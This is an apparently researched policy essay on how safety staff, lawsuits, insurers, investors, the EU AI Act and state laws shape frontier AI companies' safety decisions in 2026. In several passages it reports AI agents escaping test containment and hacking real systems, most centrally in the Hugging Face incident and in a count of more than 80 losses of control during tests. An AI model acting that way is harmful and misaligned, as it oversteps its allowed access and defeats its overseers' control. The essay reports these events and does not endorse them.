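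Staff had also organised before Coxon resigned. More than 1,000 employees of AI companies signed a petition called "Pacing the Frontier". By August 19, the companies had adopted the word "pacing" and also signed the letter, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Employees take little risk by signing a letter their employer supports, so the petition is weaker evidence of dissent than it sounds. Axios also noted that neither OpenAI nor Anthropic was stopping development. Altman later said that pacing meant progressing more slowly than possible, not stopping.

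### State bills and a cancelled donation

Some researchers say they helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with legislators in several states (Curi, 2026, *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion*). OpenAI backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last minute, a California bill on independent audits.

OpenAI gave a different explanation. A spokesperson told Curi that the company valued internal debate but that its positions depended on "what we're seeing in our own technology". People close to the companies gave a third explanation, that executives had come to see some regulation as inevitable and wanted to shape it. All three could be true. The evidence for the researchers' explanation comes mostly from the researchers themselves, who have reason to overestimate their influence.

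Greg Brockman's political donations are better documented. Brockman and his wife had promised $50 million to the super PAC Leading the Future, according to *OpenAI President Reportedly Pulls Support From Controversial AI Super PAC* (Yildirim, 2026). They gave half. *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026) reported that in late September Brockman told staff he had no plans to give the other $25 million and called the matter "so much of a distraction".

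Researchers at OpenAI had openly criticised the group. Lovely (2026), in *How employees forced OpenAI’s president to back down*, drew on internal messages and attributed the decision to employee pressure. Yildirim stressed a wider public backlash, which probably made the employees' objections harder to dismiss. The concession also required little of OpenAI, because the money was the Brockmans' own and cancelling the gift delayed no product.

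This kind of staff influence has critics. A source close to the Trump administration told Curi that researchers had "neutered" OpenAI and that it no longer led on policy, but a White House official disagreed and called the company an incredible partner. Policymakers complained that AI companies opposed proposals at some times and supported them at others. Researchers also complicated Anthropic's attempts to reach a deal with the Pentagon. Nobody elected these researchers, and a company is hard to negotiate with when its positions depend on internal arguments, though the same is true when they depend on investors.

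### The firings of October 1

On October 1, news broke that OpenAI had fired three members of its safety staff, two days after it signed the Joint Commitment, which included a promise to "empower an internal team". Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and the third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. Korbak had been the technical contact for METR, which OpenAI had asked to examine the incident independently.

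OpenAI said that the three safety researchers it fired had mishandled sensitive information and broken its trust. It told Fortune that it had found a pattern of misconduct, including several policy violations, but did not describe any of them (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*). The company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (Chan, 2026, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

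The three published a joint letter on October 8 and gave their own accounts:

- Korbak said that OpenAI told him, only verbally, that it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR. He replied that "Talking to METR was my job."
- Wang said OpenAI accused her of opening an executive's email. She said that the company had given her access for recruiting, and that she had asked the IT department to remove it when she no longer needed it.
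- Balesni had worked with other companies on keeping AI models possible to monitor. The letter stated that he removed sensitive details before sharing material, and he believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its short-term interests.

They also denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of Astra to The Information, a technology news site.

Outsiders cannot settle this dispute. Korbak's account and OpenAI's could both be accurate if he told METR more than company policy allowed. AI companies have good reasons to protect their information, since details of an unreleased model could help hackers or competitors. But OpenAI has not published the evidence, and it gave the same explanation for three people whose reported conduct differed greatly.

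The letter warned that such sudden dismissals were making other employees afraid to speak. Wang added that they were "not the first to be pushed out of OpenAI under suspicious circumstances". In a somewhat similar earlier case, OpenAI fired Leopold Aschenbrenner of the Superalignment team in April 2024 for allegedly leaking information. He later said he had only shared a planning document with three outside researchers, after checking it for sensitive details.

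The three also feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to end or restrict METR's work. On November 16 OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Goodfire and Transluce as four outside organisations that would evaluate the company from inside. OpenAI therefore did not drop METR, but it is harder to check whether it narrowed METR's access. The arrangement includes rules for the assessors' discussions with employees, which could give staff another way to raise concerns if they feel safe using it.

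Korbak lost his job after handling confidential information for an outside investigation, while Hubinger, who worked for a different company, kept his after expressing an alarming opinion in public. Safety staff may be free to state their views but still risk their jobs when they share the details others would need to check those views. Whistleblower laws mostly cover reports to authorities or within the company, so someone who works with a private evaluator depends heavily on the employer's own rules for protection.

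### Fears about unreleased models

On November 24, six days after OpenAI described its new review rules, Mills (2026) published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, based on interviews with more than two dozen people familiar with debates inside the two companies. They said many employees no longer believed the companies could safely release their most powerful internal models. Some thought researchers could solve the problem, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models. Several feared that executives would put profit first or had lost touch with the danger.

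The sources were anonymous, so outsiders cannot tell how many employees share these views. They may have asked for anonymity because of the firings eight weeks earlier, but employees who discuss unreleased products with reporters usually ask for it.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold back models even if doing so hurt the company, and that it had delayed the early training of a recent model to improve security.

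One proposal in these debates was to keep the strongest models inside the companies. The power to delay a release would then be much less useful, because a model can do harm without reaching customers. The research model that did most of the damage at Hugging Face had never been released. Anthropic's spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." Safety staff would also need a say over training and internal use. OpenAI's November rules address this by requiring a review before employees use a model.

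### Why safety concerns gained influence in 2026

The table sets the main events beside the political climate.

| Date | What happened to safety staff or their concerns | Political climate |
|---|---|---|
| July 2023 | OpenAI promises the Superalignment team 20% of its computing power | The White House announces voluntary commitments |
| May 2024 | OpenAI dissolves the team | SB 1047 advances in California, and companies sign the Seoul commitments |
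| First half of 2026 | OpenAI executives set aside two employees' warnings | State laws are in place, but a strict federal law is unlikely |
| August 2026 | OpenAI pauses some training | Members of Congress work on a "kill switch" bill |
| September 2026 | OpenAI pauses again and shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | President Trump opposes a slowdown and signs a voluntary agreement |
| October 2026 | OpenAI fires three safety employees | The midterm elections are a month away |
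| November 2026 | OpenAI describes new review rules | Democrats win both houses of Congress |

Regulatory threats explain these events poorly. They could explain the July 2023 promise, but OpenAI broke up the team while the threat was growing. In August 2026, the Office of Rep. Lieu's *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026) described growing efforts to introduce the "kill switch" bill, and state attorneys general were asking about the Hugging Face incident. However, Trump called the idea of a slowdown a "hoax", according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful* (2026). A federal law was still far off when OpenAI stopped its training. The November rules came two weeks after the election, but OpenAI had published an early version of the same ideas in September.

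The threat of law better explains OpenAI's support for state bills. Illinois and California could pass laws without Congress, and a company that expects a law to pass has reason to seek favourable terms.

The timing of the August pause is consistent with public alarm having caused it. In the first half of the year OpenAI refused to add monitoring, to protect its release schedule, and after the incident it accepted both the extra cost and a delay. German companies likewise gave their privacy officers more money and authority after data breaches. But OpenAI's leaders also learned in July that their test environments could not contain their models, and they might have acted on that even if no newspaper had reported it. Public alarm explains the September pause less well, because that pause followed a much smaller event.

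Executives' own assessments of their models best explain the pauses and the shelved release. Each followed test results or misconduct by a model, and the decision about Astra came within days of the tests. This order of events supports the companies' statements that they acted on evidence and not under pressure. The statements alone would prove little, because companies prefer to explain their decisions that way.

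Safety staff can still have influence under this explanation, because they design and run many of the tests. The two employees who sent emails and the staff who tested Astra both told executives about a danger, but the tests had more effect. This is probably because the Preparedness Framework specified what the company had to do about the result, and because the Hugging Face incident had already shown what could happen. A safety team may therefore gain more by writing such a rule in advance than by getting access to executives.

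Scarce talent helps explain the companies' politics. Competition for researchers in 2025 pushed the pay of the most sought-after into the hundreds of millions of dollars, Curi reports, and an OpenAI investor said that chief executives had to take safety seriously and accept regulation to keep them. A researcher who leaves can also strengthen a competitor, as Leike and Schulman did when they joined Anthropic. Dropping a donation or supporting a state bill is a small concession to keep such people. Scarce talent does not explain why OpenAI changed course between spring and August, however, since its researchers were no easier to replace in the spring.

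This bargaining power protects researchers most when many act together or when one has rare skills, and it protects a programme manager much less. OpenAI could keep working after losing three safety employees, but it could not have survived losing the 730 employees who threatened to quit in 2023. Researchers would also have less bargaining power if AI systems took over more of their work.

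## Courts, insurers, investors and foreign regulators as sources of pressure

Congress has not passed a law on frontier AI, but plaintiffs, insurers, shareholders and foreign regulators can still put pressure on AI companies. OpenAI faced at least 15 new lawsuits in October and November 2026, nine of them from American states. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) counts 13 in two days of October.

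### Wrongful-death suits over chatbots

In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who died by suicide, sued OpenAI for wrongful death, negligence and selling a defective product. They alleged that the company could block requests for copyrighted material but had chosen not to use the same technology on conversations about self-harm. On the day they sued, OpenAI published a list of safeguards it hoped to improve, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). It had presumably already been working on some of them.

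In February 2026 a San Francisco court coordinated twelve cases against OpenAI (National Law Review, *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI*, 2026). By September, plaintiffs had filed more than 30 suits against AI companies over suicides, shootings and other harms suffered or caused by chatbot users.

The lawsuits most relevant to internal advocates concern a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, in February 2026. Eight months earlier, OpenAI's software had flagged the account of the alleged shooter, Jesse Van Rootselaar, for violent content. About a dozen employees discussed alerting the Canadian police, and managers decided against it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. OpenAI banned the account, but Van Rootselaar opened another.

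Seven families sued in April 2026, and 30 people who had been at the school filed complaints in September. *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (Bond, 2026) reported their new allegation that OpenAI's global affairs team, which handles public relations, had overruled the company's threat investigators. Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, called this false and said the investigators reported to him. No court has ruled on the allegation.

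OpenAI changed its practices well before any verdict. On February 26 its vice president of global policy, O'Leary (2026), wrote to Canada's AI minister that in June 2025 the account had not met the company's threshold for calling the police, but that it would meet the current one, which OpenAI had loosened some months earlier. O'Leary also promised a direct contact for the Canadian police and better detection of banned users who return. The letter came two days after a meeting with Canadian ministers and several weeks before the April lawsuits, so political pressure from abroad probably explains the new promises better than litigation.

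### When a warning becomes evidence

Plaintiffs can demand a company's internal documents, and a written warning from an employee can show that the company knew about a danger. According to the legal newspaper Daily Journal, the judge in a federal wrongful-death case over ChatGPT observed that failure-to-warn claims depend on the specific risks the defendant knew about. California juries can also award punitive damages, which go beyond the victim's loss, if a company consciously disregarded people's safety and an officer, director or manager with real authority took part or approved. A company therefore takes a greater legal risk by ignoring an email to top executives than by ignoring a complaint to a colleague.

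Suppose a release has a 2 percent chance of causing a harm that leads to a lawsuit. A jury would award $100 million if nobody had warned the company, and $400 million if executives had ignored a written warning. The warning therefore raises the expected cost of releasing from $2 million to $8 million. If a delay would cost $5 million, a company that cares only about money will delay only if it has been warned.

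The same incentive can work against safety staff. Executives may tell employees to stop putting concerns in writing, or to send them only to company lawyers, whose advice plaintiffs usually cannot obtain. They may also prefer not to look for dangers. OpenAI had a warning about Van Rootselaar because it scanned conversations and employed investigators. A company that did neither would have had less to explain in court. According to the AI Incident Database, the Tumbler Ridge families allege that OpenAI also feared setting a precedent of calling the police about every user who planned violence.

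State lawyers now routinely use companies' internal warnings in lawsuits. In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI, accusing it of "suppressing internal safety warnings" (Florida Attorney General, *Attorney General James Uthmeier Files First-in-the-Nation State-Led Lawsuit Against OpenAI*), and asked the court to hold Sam Altman personally liable. Personal liability could matter more to a chief executive than a fine the company can easily pay. Eight other states sued in October, citing whistleblowers and OpenAI's failure to give safety research the computing power it had promised. States can therefore use a broken pledge as evidence of deception, much as the Federal Trade Commission can.

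There is little sign so far that lawsuits have made executives listen to employees' concerns. OpenAI was already defending the twelve coordinated cases when its executives set aside two employees' emails about poor monitoring in the first half of 2026. Executives may not have seen a connection, however, because the cases concerned conversations with ChatGPT and the emails were about tests of unreleased models.

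### Suits over AI agents and frontier development

In the Hugging Face incident, frontier research itself caused a harm that plaintiffs could sue over. On September 29, 2026, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, a nonprofit, sued OpenAI under California's computer crime law. The suit relied on a state law, in force since January, that bars a developer from arguing in its defence that its AI "autonomously caused the harm". Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofit Sues OpenAI Over Agents' Hugging Face Breach* (2026) reports that OpenAI called the suit "completely without merit".

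California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16. He blamed an "internal culture" that put growth and speed above safety, according to The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026). OpenAI replied that the state had singled it out for a problem that every major AI lab had found. The objection has some basis, since models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked real systems during tests.

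California has accused OpenAI of creating a public nuisance and misleading people about its testing, according to *California sues OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack by its AI agents* (Stanciuc, 2026). The state wants the company to stop the harm, give up the money it made and pay $2,500 per violation. OpenAI had told the state that it lost control of agents more than 80 times during tests. If each incident counted as one violation, the fines would total about $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. They could be far larger if the court counts each misled user as a violation.

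An order to change how OpenAI tests its models would matter more than those fines, because it could give safety staff a rule that executives cannot waive. But the judge would need to know what good containment requires, and the state has struggled to find out what happened inside the company. Bonta subpoenaed OpenAI in September, and California says the company handed over mostly public information, blog posts and redacted documents.

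On November 12, four nonprofits, including the consumer group Public Citizen, asked a court to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI business from developing or deploying new models. They complain that no other industry may treat "its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). They argue that California's Unfair Competition Law already forbids practices such as building AI that improves itself, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026).

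The nonprofits face serious obstacles. Private plaintiffs can use that law only if they have lost money or property, and a judge may think that a legislature should decide whether to halt an industry. The nonprofits also rely heavily on executives' warnings about catastrophe, so company lawyers may now advise executives to say less about danger. Safety staff would then have fewer public statements to hold their superiors to.

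### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

In 2025 two state attorneys general changed OpenAI's structure without going to court. OpenAI wanted to turn its business into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company with a stated public purpose. OpenAI was incorporated in Delaware and based in California, and the attorneys general of both states oversee charitable assets. They could have sued to block the plan, so OpenAI negotiated with them for months. That October, Rob Bonta of California and Kathy Jennings of Delaware let the plan proceed on several conditions.

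The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. Its Safety and Security Committee can require extra safeguards and halt a release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would allow it. The committee's chair sits on the nonprofit's board but not the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests.

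The rule on directors' duties could help internal advocates a good deal, because a safety researcher who takes a dispute to the board can object if a director argues that a delay would cost too much. The committee can also overrule the chief executive. But it depends on employees for information, and its explicit power is to halt releases, whereas the Hugging Face incident involved tests of an unreleased model. OpenAI attributed its August 2026 slowdown to its Preparedness Framework, so that episode does not show the committee using its power.

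The attorneys general had this leverage because OpenAI needed their approval by a certain date. Anthropic and Google sought no similar approval and faced no such conditions. Bonta can still enforce the binding agreement, and he opened an investigation of OpenAI within a year of signing it. Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026) recounts both events from Politico's reporting.

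### Insurers

An insurer can reward safety by charging careful customers less. Suppose an AI company wants $100 million of cover and the insurer thinks a claim for the full amount has a 2 percent chance each year. The insurer must charge at least $2 million a year to cover its expected losses. If better monitoring halves the risk, the premium can fall by $1 million, so monitoring that costs $600,000 pays for itself. A safety team could take that saving to the finance department, which may care little about arguments over AI alignment.

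Insurers can also inspect their customers. Nineteenth-century American boiler insurers sent engineers to examine the boilers they covered. A few firms are trying something similar with AI. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, a start-up launched in July 2025, combines a safety standard and audits with insurance for AI agents. That year another start-up, Armilla, began offering cover, backed by insurers at Lloyd's of London, for losses from AI that performs badly. These products mostly suit businesses that use AI, and their coverage limits are far too low for a catastrophe at a frontier company.

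Larger insurers moved towards excluding AI. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that AIG, Great American and W.R. Berkley had asked American regulators for permission to offer policies that exclude AI liabilities, though AIG said it had no plans yet to use its exclusion. Verisk, which writes standard policy wording for American insurers, introduced optional exclusions for generative AI from January 2026.

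An insurer that excludes a kind of loss from cover has no reason to reward safeguards against it. The company then bears the loss itself, which could make it more careful if it has enough money to lose. The Financial Times reported in October 2025 that OpenAI had obtained up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks, though one of its sources thought the amount was much lower. OpenAI and Anthropic were considering using investors' money to settle claims.

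Insurers are wary partly because AI losses may happen together. They can cover house fires because few of their customers' houses burn down in the same week, but a fault in one widely used model could lead to claims from thousands of customers at once. Insurers also lack the long record of claims that they use to set prices for cars and houses. Nuclear operators must buy liability insurance, but no law requires frontier AI companies to do so, and a company that finds an insurer's conditions too strict can go without.

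### Investors

Shareholders can protect their money by selling their shares, voting against directors or suing. They might want more testing if they fear lawsuits, or an earlier release if they fear a competitor. Some of Anthropic's investors have wanted its chief executive to talk less about danger.

A company that goes public must tell buyers about important risks in a prospectus, and they can sue if it misled them. Anthropic filed to go public in October 2026, and its prospectus includes warnings about liability. Such warnings are weak evidence of what executives believe, because lawyers list many risks so that shareholders who lose money will have a harder case against the company.

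Still, the duty to disclose gives company lawyers a reason to listen to safety staff. If a researcher finds a danger that contradicts the prospectus, the lawyers have to decide whether to tell investors. American law also protects employees of listed companies who report suspected securities fraud, including to a supervisor, and the Securities and Exchange Commission can pay whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of large penalties. That protection covers reports that investors were deceived, so it does little for an employee who thinks a fully disclosed risk is unacceptable.

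Public shareholders will have almost no say in Anthropic's decisions. Fortune reported that a majority of the board is elected by the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are not allowed to hold Anthropic stock directly. A single share held through the seven co-founders' company carries 50.1 percent of the vote on nearly everything else. Investors therefore cannot force Anthropic to do either less safety work or more, and the standing of its safety staff depends mainly on the views of the founders and trustees.

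Investors who own shares across the whole economy, such as some pension funds, have a better reason to want caution, because they would lose more from an AI disaster than they could gain from one developer's success. They could press several developers to slow down together, which would also reduce each company's fear of being overtaken. But they would need votes to do this, and their votes carry little weight at companies controlled by their founders.

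### The European Union's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, puts legal duties on developers of general-purpose models sold in Europe, wherever the developer is based. All of them must document their models and have a copyright policy. The Act presumes that a model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, assess and reduce serious risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against theft.

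These duties are broad, and in July 2025 the European Commission published a code of practice explaining how companies can meet them. Independent experts wrote it with comments from companies and campaign groups. Signing is voluntary, but the duties apply whether or not a company signs, so the arrangement is close to co-regulation. Signatories promise to write a safety framework, decide in advance which risks they will not accept, and report to the Commission's AI Office on each model. Every signatory must examine four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological and nuclear weapons.

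The code also covers the standing of safety staff. Signatories promise to say who is responsible for managing serious risks and to give those people enough money, staff, computing power and access to information. They also promise not to retaliate against workers who take concerns about such risks to the authorities. If a signatory failed its safety staff as OpenAI failed its Superalignment team, the code would at least give a regulator a reason to ask questions.

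OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and the French company Mistral were among the first 26 signatories. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show the Commission how it does so.

| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| August 2, 2025 | Duties on new general-purpose models |
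| August 2, 2026 | The Commission can enforce those duties with fines, and EU whistleblower protection covers reports of breaches |
| August 2, 2027 | Duties on general-purpose models released before August 2025 |
| December 2, 2027 | Most rules for "high-risk" uses, such as recruitment (originally August 2026) |
| August 2, 2028 | Rules for high-risk AI inside regulated products, such as medical devices (originally August 2027) |

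Companies and governments pressed the EU to delay its AI Act further. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, asked for a two-year pause. The Trump administration criticised European technology rules as a burden on American companies. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk uses, and negotiators for the European Parliament and national governments agreed on the later dates in May 2026. They did not change the date when enforcement begins for general-purpose models.

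The Commission can fine developers of these models up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It can also demand documents, test models and order companies to withdraw them from the European market. American privacy chiefs gained influence under similar conditions, with vague duties and a regulator that could punish companies. These conditions should help employees who can explain what the AI Office will accept, particularly safety researchers who know the models well.

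The code may also help lawyers who know only how to write reports. French and Spanish privacy officers spent much of their time on paperwork, and a company could also satisfy the code with paperwork. A developer can also release a model later in Europe, or not at all, and carry on as usual elsewhere. The Act mainly covers models on the European market, so it is unclear how far it applies to models that a company only tests or uses internally. Its whistleblower protection depends on the laws of member states and may do little for a researcher in San Francisco.

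### Speed, expertise and disasters that have not happened

| Source of pressure | Speed | Expertise | Grip on a catastrophe that has not happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Courts and state attorneys general | Days for an urgent order, often years for a verdict | Judges rely on outside experts but can order companies to hand over documents | Weak, because most claims need an injury |
| Insurers | Usually once a year, when a policy is renewed | Good on common losses, poor on new ones | Weak, because policies cap or exclude the largest losses |
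| Investors | Immediate for share prices, slower for votes and suits | Limited to what the company discloses | Weak, because shareholders can lose only what they invested |
| European Union | Slow to write rules and bring cases | A specialist office that can test models | Strongest, because companies must assess risks before a release |

Courts can act quickly when the danger is specific. In April 2026, within days of a woman's request, a San Francisco judge ordered OpenAI to keep an alleged stalker's account blocked. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says* quotes her lawyer as saying the judge needed "less than one business day". That case concerned one account and one identifiable victim. Deciding whether an unreleased model might escape its developer's control would take far more expertise.

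Very large harms also weaken financial pressure, because a company can lose no more than it owns. Suppose a company worth $1 trillion has a 1 percent chance of causing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $100 billion, but the company's own expected loss is only $10 billion. It would refuse to spend $20 billion on safeguards that removed the danger, although society would gain an expected $80 billion. Insurance does not solve this problem, because no insurer would sell a $10 trillion policy.

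The legal scholar Gabriel Weil has proposed that courts award punitive damages after smaller accidents that could have been much worse, so that companies pay for the catastrophic risk while they still can. The Hugging Face incident would be a natural test case, since the agents did limited damage but showed that OpenAI could not contain them. Under such a rule, a safety team could warn executives about the cost of near misses, which happen far more often than disasters. Courts have not adopted the idea, and juries would have to set damages for harm that never happened.

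European rules could make American lawsuits more effective. When a company reports to the AI Office on a model's dangers, it creates a dated record of what it knew, which a plaintiff in California might later obtain. That possibility could lead executives to take the people who write the report more seriously, or lead lawyers to edit it more heavily before the company submits it.

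## A pending threat compared with an enacted minimum rule

By December 2026, American AI companies faced strict bills in Congress that might never pass and milder laws already enacted in California, New York and Illinois. Pending bills and enacted laws affect a company's safety work differently, and each can partly make up for the other's weaknesses.

### The case for each

A threat lets the firm choose its method, so its engineers can pick whichever safeguard suits their product and replace it when they find a better one. A threat can also lead a firm to do more than the eventual law requires, because a cautious firm prepares for the strictest bill under discussion and legislators often settle for less. In the earlier example based on Glachant's model, a firm would accept a restraint level of up to 7 to avoid a lobbying fight over a law that would have required only 6.

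An enacted minimum rule lasts longer than a threat, so it can produce more restraint over time. The firm described earlier will accept restraint of up to 5.5 when a law has a 30 percent chance of passing, and up to 2.2 when the chance is 5 percent. If legislators take an interest in only two years out of ten, and the chance is 30 percent in those years and 5 percent in the others, the threat produces at most 28.6 units of restraint over the decade. An enacted rule requiring a level of 3 produces 30, provided the firm obeys it.

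A rule also binds competitors, so a careful company has less reason to fear that a rival will overtake it by skipping the same tests. Safety staff can cite the rule to a manager, who can easily overrule their opinion about a risk but needs a lawyer's advice before going against a statute.

The main objection to threats is that they fade. The online advertising networks' self-imposed rules, for example, weakened after 2001. Enacted minimum rules can turn effort into paperwork, as happened to many French and Spanish privacy officers. They can also keep companies from doing more than the law requires, because a manager can tell an employee who asks for more that the company already complies. Malhotra and colleagues found that modest voluntary steps reduced support for strict laws, and a modest law could plausibly do the same, making a strict one less likely.

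### Promises made under inspection

Short and Toffel (2010), in *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic*, studied what makes a company keep a promise to police itself. They sampled American industrial facilities subject to the Clean Air Act between 1993 and 2003. The Environmental Protection Agency offered lower fines to companies that looked for their own violations, reported them and fixed them. A facility that used this offer was in effect promising to police itself. Short and Toffel then checked whether its compliance practices and results improved.

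Facilities were more likely to follow through on their promises to self-regulate when regulators watched them and their competitors closely. They were less likely to follow through when they had made the promise under an explicit threat of sanctions. Facilities with a poor compliance record were also significantly less likely to follow through. Short and Toffel concluded that self-regulation can make use of a company's own wish to behave well but cannot replace ordinary enforcement.

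They explain this by arguing that an explicit threat weakens that wish. Managers who volunteer may come to see self-policing as part of the job, while those who give in to a threat may stop once it passes. But the agency probably threatened the companies it trusted least, and a statistical comparison can only partly correct for that.

The study also provides little evidence about threats of new legislation. Every facility in it already had to obey the Clean Air Act, so it compared ways of enforcing an existing law. Its results still suggest a problem for the Joint Commitment that AI companies signed in September 2026. The companies signed without an explicit threat of sanctions, which should help, but no government inspector checks whether they keep their word.

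### The nuclear operators' institute

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations in December 1979, nine months after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island. Joseph Rees called his 1994 history of the institute *Hostages of Each Other* because a serious accident at one plant could turn the public and the government against all of them. Federal law also makes every operator contribute if an accident costs more than the plant's insurance covers.

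The institute's inspection teams, which include staff from other operators, grade each plant. At a private annual meeting, its president told the industry's chief executives which plants had done well and which had done badly, so a poor grade embarrassed an executive in front of peers. The industry's mutual insurer covered only members of the institute and considered the institute's ratings when setting premiums.

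The institute could not fine a plant or close it, and persuasion sometimes failed. It criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. In March 1987 the Nuclear Regulatory Commission ordered the plant to shut down after learning that control-room operators had slept on duty. The institute then sent the owner's directors a harsh assessment of the company's recovery plans, and the two top executives left. Peer pressure seems to have worked much better once the regulator had acted.

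This arrangement limited what the public could learn. Operators spoke frankly to the institute because it kept its reports confidential. In 1992 a federal appeals court allowed the commission to withhold its copies of the reports from a campaign group, so neighbours of a badly run plant could not read the industry's own assessment of it.

AI companies share a risk, since an accident at one could bring strict laws on all of them, but they lack most of the other conditions the nuclear industry had. Their industry body does not inspect its members, large insurers have been moving towards excluding AI, and no federal agency stations staff at AI developers as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at nuclear power plants. Electricity companies in the 1980s also mostly served separate territories, so sharing a safety lesson did not help a competitor take their customers.

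### The enforcement pyramid

In their 1992 book *Responsive Regulation*, Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite described how a regulator can combine rules and threats. They pictured enforcement as a pyramid. The regulator starts at the wide base with persuasion, which is cheap and is enough for most firms. If persuasion fails, the regulator sends a warning letter, then seeks a civil penalty, then a criminal one, and finally suspends or revokes the firm's licence. When the firm starts to cooperate, the regulator moves back down.

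The steps matter because a regulator with only one penalty is easy to ignore. If it can only close a firm, it will almost never do so, and the firm knows this. If it can only impose a small fine, the firm may treat the fine as a cost of doing business. With several steps, the regulator can credibly threaten the next one.

Ayres and Braithwaite drew a second pyramid for whole industries. A government first lets an industry regulate itself. If that fails, the government moves to "enforced self-regulation" and then to detailed rules with increasingly automatic punishment. Under enforced self-regulation, each company writes its own rules, an agency approves them or sends them back, and breaking them becomes an offence. The minimum rule is specific to each company, and the threat is that the government will write the next version itself.

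Their scheme also gives internal advocates a legal role. Managers can still overrule the head of the company's compliance group, but that person must then report it to the agency. This duty might lead compliance heads to raise fewer disagreements, or managers to stop asking for their advice.

The pyramid depends on the regulator being able to see what a firm does and getting another chance to respond. Neither is certain with advanced AI, where tests happen in private and one failure could be catastrophic. American policy has not followed the pyramid's steps. The Commerce Department began close to the top in June 2026, when it forced Anthropic to withdraw its two best models. California has the lower steps, but the strongest penalty in its new AI law is a fine. The federal bills of December 2026 would add a power to block dangerous models.

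### What California and New York require

California Governor Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower law, in September 2025 after vetoing SB 1047. New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version of the RAISE Act on March 27, 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Both laws place their main duties on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue whose models take more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations to train. The table draws on the texts of the two laws, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026).

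| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Safety framework | Publish and follow one that describes the company's approach to ten topics | The same ten topics, described "in detail" |
| Report of a critical safety incident | Within 15 days of discovering it | Within 72 hours of having reason to believe it happened |
| Report of imminent danger to life | Within 24 hours | Within 24 hours |
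| Whistleblower protection | For staff who manage the risk of critical incidents | None in the act |
| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Who receives reports | The state's Office of Emergency Services | A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which can make further rules |

The ten topics include how the company decides that a model is dangerous, what safeguards it then applies, whether it uses outside evaluators, and how it handles risks from models that only its own staff use. Neither law sets a limit on how dangerous a model may be or a minimum standard for safeguards. A company may change its framework at any time, as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can sue for the penalties.

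California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both lost their stricter provisions during drafting and amendment. According to an analysis by the California Legislature, late amendments to SB 53 cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protection, and made assessments of internally used models confidential. New York reduced its earlier penalties of $10 million and $30 million, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. Earlier drafts had also included outside audits and whistleblower protection, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*. CSIS found that California had also added and then removed mandatory outside evaluation, while Illinois kept it.

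*Trust but Verify* (Singer et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing such laws, defends the general approach. Companies hold most of the expertise, so the state trusts them to design their own safeguards, collects evidence about how well these work, and can use it to write better rules later. This depends on the state receiving the evidence, and the report's summary says California still needs to make sure it hears enough about serious incidents.

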